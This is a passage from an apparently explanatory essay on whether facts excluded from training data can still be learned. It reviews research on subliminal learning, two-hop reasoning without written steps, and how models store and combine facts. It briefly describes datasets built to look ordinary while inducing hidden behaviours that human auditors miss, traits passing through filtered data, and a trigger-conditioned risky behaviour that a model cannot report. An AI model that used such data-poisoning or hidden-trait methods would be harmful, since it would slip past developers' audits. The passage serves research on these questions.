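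From the third round on, GPT-4o named Axolotl more often than either of the other chatbots. It also learned the behaviour faster than a control model that had never trained on the descriptions. Half of its words began with vowels after four rounds, while the control took seven. But by the sixth round, GPT-4o named Axolotl less often than it had before the first round, possibly because it was forgetting the descriptions. GPT-4o mini learned the behaviour no faster than its control.

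This is weak evidence, since it comes from one chatbot and one of two models. *Cross-context abduction*, an earlier write-up of the work, calls the results on names noisy and warns that they had not yet been tested extensively for repeatability. It also notes that training may merely have linked the name Pangolin to German words, with no reasoning about who wrote them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* suggests testing this by asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. A model that relied on simple association should have trouble answering.

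GPT-4o had already been finetuned on descriptions of the chatbots when it was given the sample replies, so it was still recognizing a source it had been trained on descriptions of. The result suggests that a few hundred descriptions can be enough for a model to recognize a source, even one that isn't famous. If the remaining data describe Mira's unusual writing habits and include an anonymous report written that way, a model might infer that she wrote it even if no document names her as the author.

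### Subliminal learning

In all of these experiments, the training data contained clues that a well-informed reader could use. Subliminal learning does not rely on such clues. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) defines it as a student model acquiring a teacher model's traits by training on outputs whose meaning is unrelated to those traits.

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal if it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

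Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise a theoretical explanation based on those shared weights. A simplified version starts with a student whose weights are *θ* and a teacher whose weights are *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that made the teacher prefer owls. For any input *x*, their outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)*δ*, where the matrix *J*(*x*) gives the effect of each weight on each output. One training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

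Δ = *η* *J*(*x*)ᵀ *J*(*x*) *δ*,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

*δ* · Δ = *η* ‖*J*(*x*)*δ*‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves towards it, even if *x* has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the same change in weights would then have different effects. It also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact probabilities, and the numbers a teacher generates are only a noisy sample of those.

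In subliminal learning, the student picks up the teacher's trait without inferring it from the meaning of the data. Anyone who knows some geography can work out from the distances that City 50337 is Paris, even if the wording changes, but the teacher's numbers don't describe owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, although a paraphrase preserves meaning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a study that traced most of the effect to a small set of tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When the researchers ignored those tokens in training, most of the effect disappeared.

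The numbers do carry statistical information about the trait, because a teacher that prefers owls produces slightly different sequences from one that prefers cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also mentions researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from such data by optimising a prompt. Someone with access to a suitable model may therefore be able to infer the trait from the data, even if no human reader could. This makes premise (3) even harder to establish for data that another model generated.

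Later research found a more complicated role for starting weights. Tang and colleagues ran many versions of the experiment on small Pythia models with 160 million weights, and compared the students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.

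The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models it tested. An OLMo student's preference for dogs rose the most, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and a preference for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. Shared starting weights thus seem to make transmission much stronger without being strictly necessary.

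Subliminal learning can also transfer skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters to 59.8%, compared with 27.3% without it. A student also partly learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. It can't have recognised that network from pretraining, and its training data didn't describe it. However, the effect was significant only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the student never matched the teacher.

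A teacher that had learned Mira's birth year might therefore pass it to a student through unrelated text. These experiments tested preferences and skills, and an exact year may be harder to transmit. Zhao and Zhong found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's rather than the same one.

### Why a content search misses these leaks

A search of the training data can't prove that a fact was excluded if the search misses harmless biographical facts or a teacher model's numbers. It would miss both, because what the model learns from them isn't written in any single record. Some training methods leave even less to find. Tang and colleagues tested one in which the student wrote its own training text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities for each next token. They screened the text for the target animal and associated words, but the preference for bears still passed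 between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of the signal may then be in the probabilities, which a text search doesn't examine.

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs therefore needs to know what the teacher trained on. If the teacher learned the excluded fact, the fact could still pass from the teacher's weights to the student's, even with a flawless proof about the student's text. Premise (1) would have to cover every teacher as well as the starting weights.

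Reading the data more carefully may not be enough either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary finetuning data but each induce one of eight target behaviours. They selected datasets whose effects would surprise a human auditor, and many of the datasets worked on models of different families and sizes. Leading AI models predicted the side effects better than people did, so a developer who screens data for such leaks probably shouldn't rely on human reviewers alone.

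## Combining separately learned facts without written reasoning

In most of the experiments described so far, many clues pointed to one value, person or trait. Mira's birth year can be inferred from only two documents, and both are needed. To give the year immediately, a model has to recall both facts and combine them without writing anything down. If it can do this, premise (4) is false.

Researchers usually study this kind of deduction with two-hop questions. Let *e* be the entity that a question names, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be relations, such as "spouse of", that each lead from one entity to another. The answer is

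*r*₂(*r*₁(*e*)).

For example, Balesni and colleagues asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. Here *e* is Russ, *r*₁ gives a person's spouse and *r*₂ gives a person's city of birth. The first hop, *r*₁(Russ), is Hay, and the second, *r*₂(Hay), is Showing. Hay is the bridge entity because she links the two facts and the question doesn't name her. In Mira's case, the bridge entity is the Rivna bridge, and the model also has to subtract 30 from the year the bridge opened.

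### How shortcuts arise

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity, as with the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson. If several web pages about a family reunion mention both Russ and Showing, the model may answer "Showing" without having learned who Russ married.

This is why Yang and colleagues discarded every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of the documents they searched. They also tried to remove questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. On the remaining questions, performance depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. When models knew both underlying facts, the best of them combined the facts about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year.

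A developer who excludes a fact screens the training data in a similar way. Deleting every record that contains both "Mira" and "1989" also deletes the text that could have taught the model to associate them directly. Models therefore probably answer unscreened two-hop questions correctly more often than they would infer an excluded fact.

### The reversal curse and other early failures

Early experiments suggested that models could deduce very little from facts in their weights. In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. They tested GPT-4 on many celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

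Reversing a fact involves only that fact, so it should be easier than answering a two-hop question. A model that can't reverse a fact is also limited in which pairs of facts it can chain. If the training data says only that Hay's husband is Russ, a model may be able to name Hay's husband but not Russ's spouse, which it needs to do to find where Russ's spouse was born.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can combine two facts it learned in finetuning. The researchers invented people with names such as XenoGlimmer and gave them birth years from 1991 to 2010. In one task, they finetuned Llama 2 13B on one person's birth year and on the fact that a second person was born in the same year, then asked for the second person's birth year. The model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among the 20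 years. When the researchers put the two facts in the prompt instead, it was right every time.

Placing the facts side by side in the training text raised the score only to 6%, and adding examples that also gave the conclusion raised it only to 7.5%. Four other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, had similar trouble.

Part of the problem was recall. Even after Hu and colleagues trained the model to write out which person shared the birth year, it never named the right one. They linked this failure to the reversal curse. Their training format may also have contributed, because the examples about shared birth years were yes-or-no questions that already named both people, so they did little to teach the model to produce one name from the other.

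Later research has weakened both of these negative results. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model with a billion weights reached 50% on reversal tasks after finetuning on a modified mix of data that did not contain the training statements in reverse. The paper attributes the remaining failures to a shortcut the model learned. A developer therefore can't assume that a supporting fact is harmless just because the training data state it in the reverse of the direction an inference needs. Whether models fail to combine two facts depends on which facts they are.

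### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 couples, each described by two facts, a marriage and a birthplace. For 450 couples, the training data included both facts separately and the answer to the two-hop question, with and without the intermediate step, to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways, which made 68,580 training examples.

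Finetuning taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o the separate facts almost perfectly. All four did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but scored no better than chance without written reasoning. For Llama and Qwen, whose answer probabilities could be measured, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled among the questions, so the models were not close to succeeding.

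The researchers tried to fix this by controlling where in Llama 3 the facts were stored and by training the model to represent the bridge entity internally, but neither worked.

Llama 3 did combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document, although unrelated text between them could lower its accuracy. It also had some success when the facts were in the prompt along with facts about ten other couples. The same-document result matters less for an excluded fact, because a reader could learn where Russ's spouse was born from any single document that gives both Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace. Premise (2) requires the developer to have found and removed such documents. Premise (4) has to cover the facts that remain in separate documents, which the models completely failed to combine.

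### One invented fact and one natural fact

Balesni and colleagues then replaced the second invented fact with one that the model had learned in pretraining. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and asked it who created her favourite language. The model could know only from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 facts each, on subjects such as countries of birth and programming languages.

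The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it could combine the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both. Nadia does not exist, so no document can have linked her to Odersky. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can combine two facts it learned separately.

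The contrast with the earlier result is surprising because this time the researchers had not trained the model on any two-hop questions. In preliminary tests, they found that differences in the finetuning settings did not explain the contrast either. They considered whether the model might store facts from finetuning differently from facts from pretraining. That could explain why the model fails to combine two invented facts, but not why it combines an invented fact with a natural one.

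The result suggests that a model is more likely to infer an excluded fact when an obscure supporting fact leads to a well-known one. If the Rivna bridge were as famous as the Golden Gate Bridge, a single magazine profile linking Mira to it might be enough for the model to make the inference. If the bridge's opening year appears only in one article about regional transport, both supporting facts are obscure, and the experiment with two invented facts is the closer comparison.

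The order of the facts may matter too. In all of these tests, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could start from a famous person and then use an obscure fact about someone connected to them, such as the birthplace of a president's little-known cousin.

### Which facts a model has practised combining

Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out what a model needs in order to combine separately learned facts. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group.

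The pretraining data contained five wordings of each person's biography. For one group, the exposed group, it also contained two-hop statements, some written as sentences and others as structured records. Some of these statements omitted the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). After pretraining, the researchers finetuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

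Across nine mixtures of training data, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached at most 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about the exposed test group, and 1% or 2% on those about the unexposed group. A Llama-style model of the same size reached at most 78% for the exposed group and 2% for the unexposed group. GPT-2 models with 354 million and 774 million weights, trained without the two-hop statements, also scored 1% on the unexposed group, although they recalled 94% of the separate facts.

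Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can make this kind of inference about a person only if that person appeared in combinations of facts during pretraining. The failures on unexposed people support this conclusion for models of this size, but the successes on exposed people may be recall rather than inference, because the pretraining data stated the two-hop facts about them. The results for different wordings fit this explanation. Sentences that omitted the bridge entity, and so closely matched the test questions, raised accuracy to 54%, while sentences that named it left accuracy at 2%.

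A breakdown of the 76% result also suggests recall. That model could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it correctly answered more than 60% of the questions that depend on knowing that name. This evidence is only suggestive because the paper's figures for recalling single facts are not fully consistent.

The exposed group is also the wrong comparison for an excluded fact. A developer trying to exclude the two-hop fact would have deleted "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", because that sentence states the fact explicitly. The unexposed group is closer to Mira's situation.

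Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two hops, which Karmim and colleagues had not done. They built 40,000 facts from 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all represented by meaningless symbols. They trained an eight-layer model on all of these facts and on 273,600 two-hop combinations. The combinations used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own. They tested the model on new combinations.

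The researchers also tested a looped model, which passes its calculation through the same layers twice. They ran it with each of two model designs, on both the symbols and natural-language facts from Wikidata, a public database. The ranges in the last column cover all four combinations.

| First fact appeared in training combinations | Second fact appeared in training combinations | Standard model | Looped model |
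|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 99–100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97–99% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 74–97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 54–84% |

The standard model's success depended on how the second fact had appeared in training. If the fact had already been the second step of some combination, the model could learn to combine it with a new first fact. If the model had seen the second fact only by itself, it failed to combine the two, even though it could recall the second fact when asked directly. The paper describes the standard model's success with a new first fact as reliable in one place and partial in another, so it may be weaker than the perfect score in the first row.

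This condition could also explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Nadia had never appeared in a combination of facts, but the fact about Scala's creator probably had. For example, a sentence saying that the data-processing program Spark is written in a language created by Martin Odersky uses that fact as a second step without naming Scala. Nobody has checked whether the pretraining data contained such sentences, so this explanation is a conjecture. But it fits the failure with two invented facts, because no training example used Hay's birthplace as a second step. It also implies that the first entity need not have appeared in combinations, contrary to a broad reading of Karmim and colleagues. In their experiment, neither fact about an unexposed person had been used in a combination before, so the results could not show which one caused the failure.

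For Mira, the condition concerns the bridge's opening year. A sentence such as "the crossing that Jonas Pell designed opened in 2019" would give the model practice in using that fact as a second step. The sentence names neither Mira nor the Rivna bridge, so a developer looking only for records about Mira would have no reason to notice it.

A different model design could remove the condition, since the looped model often succeeded without it. But this may not happen in practice. Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When they trained standard and looped models on every token, both answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was absent from the two-hop training examples.

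Their own looped design passes the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were an input token. Two of its three versions answered these questions almost perfectly after training on answers alone. When training covered every token, accuracy rose and then fell. Their test was probably harder than Zhang and colleagues' test, in which a bridge entity would usually have appeared in combinations with some of its other facts.

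### Natural facts in larger models

Models have become much better at combining real-world facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

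Greenblatt chose unusual pairings so that the first entity and the answer would rarely appear together, and checked that guessing common answers would score under 5%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he did not try to search the models' training data, but probably few documents link Tesla to radon. The Gemini score is less certain because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and he acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without his seeing it.

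The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Opus 4's score fell from 31% to 17% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 46%. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute before it answers.

Some models also seem to do better when the facts are better known. When Greenblatt used facts he thought were easier to recall, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it could already recall the less prominent facts well.

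Working out Mira's birth year also takes arithmetic, which recent models can do with recalled facts. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. Adding two recalled numbers is easier than chaining two facts, because the model can recall both numbers at once, whereas in a chain it needs the first fact to find the second.

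*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts from Wikidata. It used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. From memory, the three models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly.

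These scores from memory probably overestimate how well models would infer excluded facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose first entity and answer were directly linked in Wikidata, but they did not check whether the two appeared together in training text. Their example is the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and many documents mention both *Jaws* and Steven Spielberg's birth in 1946. A developer who properly excluded that fact would have removed many of those documents.

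### Premise (4) and the models tested

The experiments with the best controls used the smallest models, and those with the largest models used natural facts:

| Study | Facts the model had to combine | Models | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Two invented facts | 7 to 13 billion weights | About chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | Two invented facts in separate documents | 7 and 8 billion weights, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Chance |
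| Balesni and colleagues | An invented fact, then a natural one | 8 billion weights | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues | Two invented facts about unexposed people | 124 to 774 million weights | 1–2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A second fact never used in training combinations | 8 layers, not looped | Near chance |
| Detkov and colleagues | Two natural facts | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | 37–64% |
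| Greenblatt | Two natural facts | GPT-4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 9.7–60% |

GPT-4o is the only large model in the table that failed to combine two invented facts, but the result doesn't clearly show that it can't combine them without written reasoning. It did worse than GPT-4o mini even with written reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues suspect this may be due to how it learns new facts through OpenAI's finetuning service. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on the strongest models of 2026.

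Results from very small models may not apply to larger ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports pretraining models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, then testing them on two-hop questions about the birth years of three people, with all the facts in the prompt. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers, the standard design for language models, beat the 33% expected from guessing, and they scored about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Since models of this size can fail even when the facts are in the prompt, their failures with facts stored in their weights may be weak evidence about models that answer such prompts perfectly.

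Premise (4) is therefore reasonably well supported for deduction in models with up to about 13 billion weights, when both supporting facts are obscure and appear only in separate documents. The support is much weaker when the second fact is well known, because even an 8-billion-weight model combined such pairs about 20% of the time. For the largest models, the premise has no good support when the second fact is well known, and it is untested when both facts are obscure.

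A developer could test its own model by asking for Mira's birth year directly, but that test might underestimate the risk. Adding filler raised Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%, and Greenblatt found that repeating the question helped about as much. Any user can add filler or repeat the question, so the developer would have to test both.

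## What happens inside the model during these inferences

A model may infer Mira's birth year during training or only when someone asks. The answer is the same either way, but the weights contain the year itself only in the first case. In the second, they contain the supporting facts and a way to combine them.

If the weights contain Mira's year, a developer might find it by examining what the model computes when it processes her name, and removing the bridge's opening year from the model would not remove hers. If the model instead works out her year when asked, the weights don't contain it, and changing the opening year in the weights from 2019 to 2016 should change the answer to 1986. Opus 4's higher scores with filler suggest that it combined some facts when asked.

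To tell these cases apart, researchers study activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt. For every token, each layer has a vector of activations, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and adds to the vector it receives from the layer below. Layers can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from later to earlier. Some methods only read the activations. Others intervene by changing them and checking whether the answer changes. Interventions give stronger evidence of what the model uses, because it may not use everything a researcher can read in its activations.

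### A direction added during finetuning

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues examined what finetuning had added to Gemma 3 12B in the locations, functions and risky-choice tasks. They had trained a small add-on in one layer, which could in principle have added a very different vector at every token. They compared what it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line. The add-on's effect on an activation vector *h* was therefore roughly

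*h* → *h* + *c* *v*,

where *v* is a fixed direction and *c* is a number that sets the strength.

To test this account, the researchers took the direction from the add-on for the function 3*x* + 2 and added it to the original model's activations, without the add-on. The model could still infer the function, though less reliably. The researchers also trained a single vector from scratch for each task, and these vectors worked at least as well as the add-ons. In the locations and functions tasks, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. An inferred identity such as "this city is Tokyo" can therefore consist of one vector that training has attached to a name. When someone asks about the city's food, the model still has to retrieve that information.

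This account leaves several results unexplained. In a fourth task, the model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. It learned this almost perfectly with either the add-on or the single vector, but in both cases it could not report that it had a trigger. Since neither method produced this self-report, the experiment can't show whether a single direction is ever enough for that kind of self-report.

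In the functions task, the learned directions also had little similarity to an obvious candidate for *v*, the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name. They had little similarity to one another when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. If finetuning simply found the model's existing representation of a concept, we would expect it to find a similar direction each time.

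The vectors were hard to interpret too. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts an activation vector directly into the tokens it makes more likely. For the cautious-choices vector, these included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. For the Tokyo vector, they were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", so someone who had isolated it could not have learned from the logit lens that it stood for Tokyo.

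The explanation also covers only finetuning of a single layer. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides related evidence from finetuning all the weights of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights each. The training examples gave each place an animal emblem in a fictional novel. European places got one animal and Asian places another, but the examples never mentioned continents. The researchers then asked the models for the emblem of a place not in the examples, such as Munich.

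They built 70 tasks like this from different relations. Before finetuning, they measured how well a linear classifier, which uses weighted sums of activations, could read the underlying answer, such as Munich's continent. Within each model, the classifier's success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the new places. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they accounted for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and examples.

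A linear classifier finds directions, so this result fits the added-direction account. It also suggests that a developer could partly predict which inferences finetuning will produce. But Mehri and Schütze measured readability without changing it, so something else could cause both the readability and the inference.

Munich's emblem also falls between inference during training and inference on request. Finetuning changed the weights so that European places lead to "crab", but the model applied this to Munich only when asked.

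### Withheld facts that models recovered during training

Two experiments on small models are closer to the problem of an excluded fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model with roughly 60 million weights from scratch on 1,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, each with one of 20 values. They withheld a tenth of the values but included about 108,000 comparisons between an entity with a withheld value and one with a given value, for instance that one was older than the other.

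This gave about 54 comparisons for each withheld value. If the values were equally likely, about 94% of the withheld ones would appear in at least one comparison with an equal, known value, so the data usually entailed them. After very long training, the model correctly compared two entities with withheld values 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers examined the model's internal calculations and found that it had inferred most of the withheld values, although no training example had them as its answer. This is good evidence that training can put an excluded fact into the weights.

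Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, withheld single facts from an eight-layer model's training data but left in two-hop statements that depended on them. In the Mira example, the data might give the opening year and designer of "Mira's bridge" without saying which bridge it is. The model could then name the missing intermediate entity.

Their explanation is that the model reads from left to right, so its activations after "Mira's bridge" are the same whether the text stops there or goes on to mention the opening year. The two-hop statements train the model to represent the Rivna bridge at that point, and single facts about other people connected with the bridge train it to turn that representation into a name.

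In another version, Ye and colleagues withheld all the individual facts used in the two-hop statements. Early in training, the model could state some of the missing facts. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on new two-hop questions continued to rise. A model can therefore keep using something that plays the role of an excluded fact after it can no longer state that fact. A developer who asked only the direct question at the end of training would miss this.

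### Two-stage lookup

The usual account of how a model answers a two-hop question is that its early layers find the bridge entity and its later layers use it to find the answer. An influential demonstration by Wang, Yue and colleagues used an eight-layer model. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates but could then answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

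To find out which activations affected the answer, the researchers changed one token of a question, recorded an activation vector, and substituted it for the corresponding vector while the model processed the original question. They then counted how often the answer changed. After grokking, the model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and later layers used it to look up the answer. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but replacing that vector had little effect on the answer. The model had apparently memorised the training combinations and was not yet using the bridge entity.

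The researchers think the lookup replaced memorisation because it needs less storage. With nine training combinations per fact, memorising everything means storing ten items for each fact, whereas the lookup stores each fact at most twice. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights, which favours efficient solutions, made grokking happen sooner.

The lookup needs a second copy because each calculation passes through the layers only once, from bottom to top. Suppose the model stores the bridge's opening year only in its early layers. By the time the calculation identifies the Rivna bridge as the subject of the question, it has already passed those layers. Training creates a copy in the later layers only if some example requires it, such as one that uses the opening year as a second step. This would explain why the small models in the previous section could not use a second fact that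 they had seen only by itself. When Wang, Yue and colleagues made the lower and upper halves of the model share the same weights, it could use such facts, although learning to do so took much longer.

Comparing two ages doesn't have this problem, because the model can look up both at once in its early layers. The same model design succeeded at comparing facts that it had seen only separately. How easily a model can infer an excluded fact therefore depends partly on whether it needs one supporting fact to find the other.

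In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested the account on OLMo-7B, a pretrained model with 32 layers. They finetuned it on invented facts while keeping some layers fixed, so it had to store the facts in the others. They then asked two-hop questions that combined each invented fact with a real one. They scored the model by the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, where 0 is the top rank.

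| Layers kept fixed | New fact comes first ("John Doe lives in Tokyo": what language do people in his city speak?) | New fact comes second ("The mayor of London is John Doe": who is mayor of the city with Tower Bridge?) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly as long as some layers could change, but which layers stored them determined how it could use them. Storage in early layers was important when the new fact came first, and storage in late layers was important when it came second. This is strong evidence for lookup on request, because if finetuning had stored the conclusions directly, there would be no clear reason for the two columns to show opposite patterns.

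The second column also bears on whether a model can start from something famous and then use an obscure fact, a question Balesni and colleagues left open. OLMo-7B could often do this even though the new fact appeared only by itself in the finetuning data, so the condition found in small models is not universal. Feng and colleagues think ordinary finetuning stores a fact in many layers at once. Their scoring is lenient, though, since a model can rank the right answer near the top without producing it. The inference also worked only with some training settings.

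*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which transplants parts of a finetuned model's weights into the original model, also found that models retrieve newly learned facts in two places, at the tokens that name the entity and at the last token before the answer. Either place was enough for some facts, while others required both.

### How models learn to combine facts

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to combine facts when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. The model could memorise each consequence separately, but it can also learn to derive the consequence from the stored fact. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on these facts and their consequences in different orders, and then on "dax" facts about new people.

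When the original facts came before their consequences, or the two were mixed together, the model inferred the right animals for the new people. When the consequences came first, it learned the training data equally well but was much worse at these inferences. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The researchers also isolated the change in OLMo-7B's weights that came from training on the consequences, and added it to a copy trained on different "dax" facts. The average rank of the animals implied by those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they added the change from a model trained only on the consequences, and the average rank was 8.38. The first change was therefore mostly a general way to get from a city to its animal.

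Ye and colleagues tracked how this ability developed in their eight-layer model. The model first memorised its data, then learned to combine facts that it had practised combining, and finally learned to start from facts it had seen only on their own. They tested whether an activation represented the bridge entity by moving it from one question to another. For example, they could take the vector for "Mira's bridge" from a question about its opening year and insert it into a question about who designed Ana's bridge. If the model then outputs the name of the designer of the Rivna bridge, the vector must represent the Rivna bridge.

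These transplants almost never worked during the memorising stage, but often worked later, mainly in the middle layers. Researchers could already read the bridge entity with the logit lens 92% of the time during the memorising stage, so being able to read it is poor evidence that the model can use it. The transplants began to work as the model came to represent the same entity in nearly the same way across different questions. But when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model, its representations became consistent well before it could answer new two-hop questions, so consistency isn't enough for the model to answer them.

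### Evidence against a strict order

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models don't always find the bridge entities before the answer. They studied GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions about real facts. To read an activation vector, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and looked at the text the model produced.

On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first bridge entity became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the tokens naming the subject. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable first, as expected, at layer 4.6, and the answer at layer 10.1. GPT-J showed the expected order on four-hop questions too, so the reversal is not equally clear in both models.

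Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that later layers select among them. They tested this by replacing activations with those from a run where they had added random noise to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations near the end of the question affected the answer more than replacing those at the subject. The effect near the end of the question was much weaker in Llama 3. They suggest that weaker models rely more on this early recall, which could also explain shortcuts.

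These results are good evidence that two-stage lookup does not fully explain longer chains. They are less relevant to Mira's birth year, which takes only two hops to infer. The questions were also about real facts, so an early answer may be a guess based on words that often appear together.

### Looking for an inferred fact in a full-scale model

| Study | Size of model | What the researchers changed |
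|---|---|---|
| Wang, Engels and colleagues | 12 billion weights | Added one direction to activations in a single layer |
| Mehri and Schütze | 2 to 27 billion | Finetuned all the weights, but did not intervene on activations |
| Wang, Yue and colleagues | About 60 million | Replaced activations with ones from an altered question |
| Ye and colleagues | About 60 million | Moved activations from one question to another |
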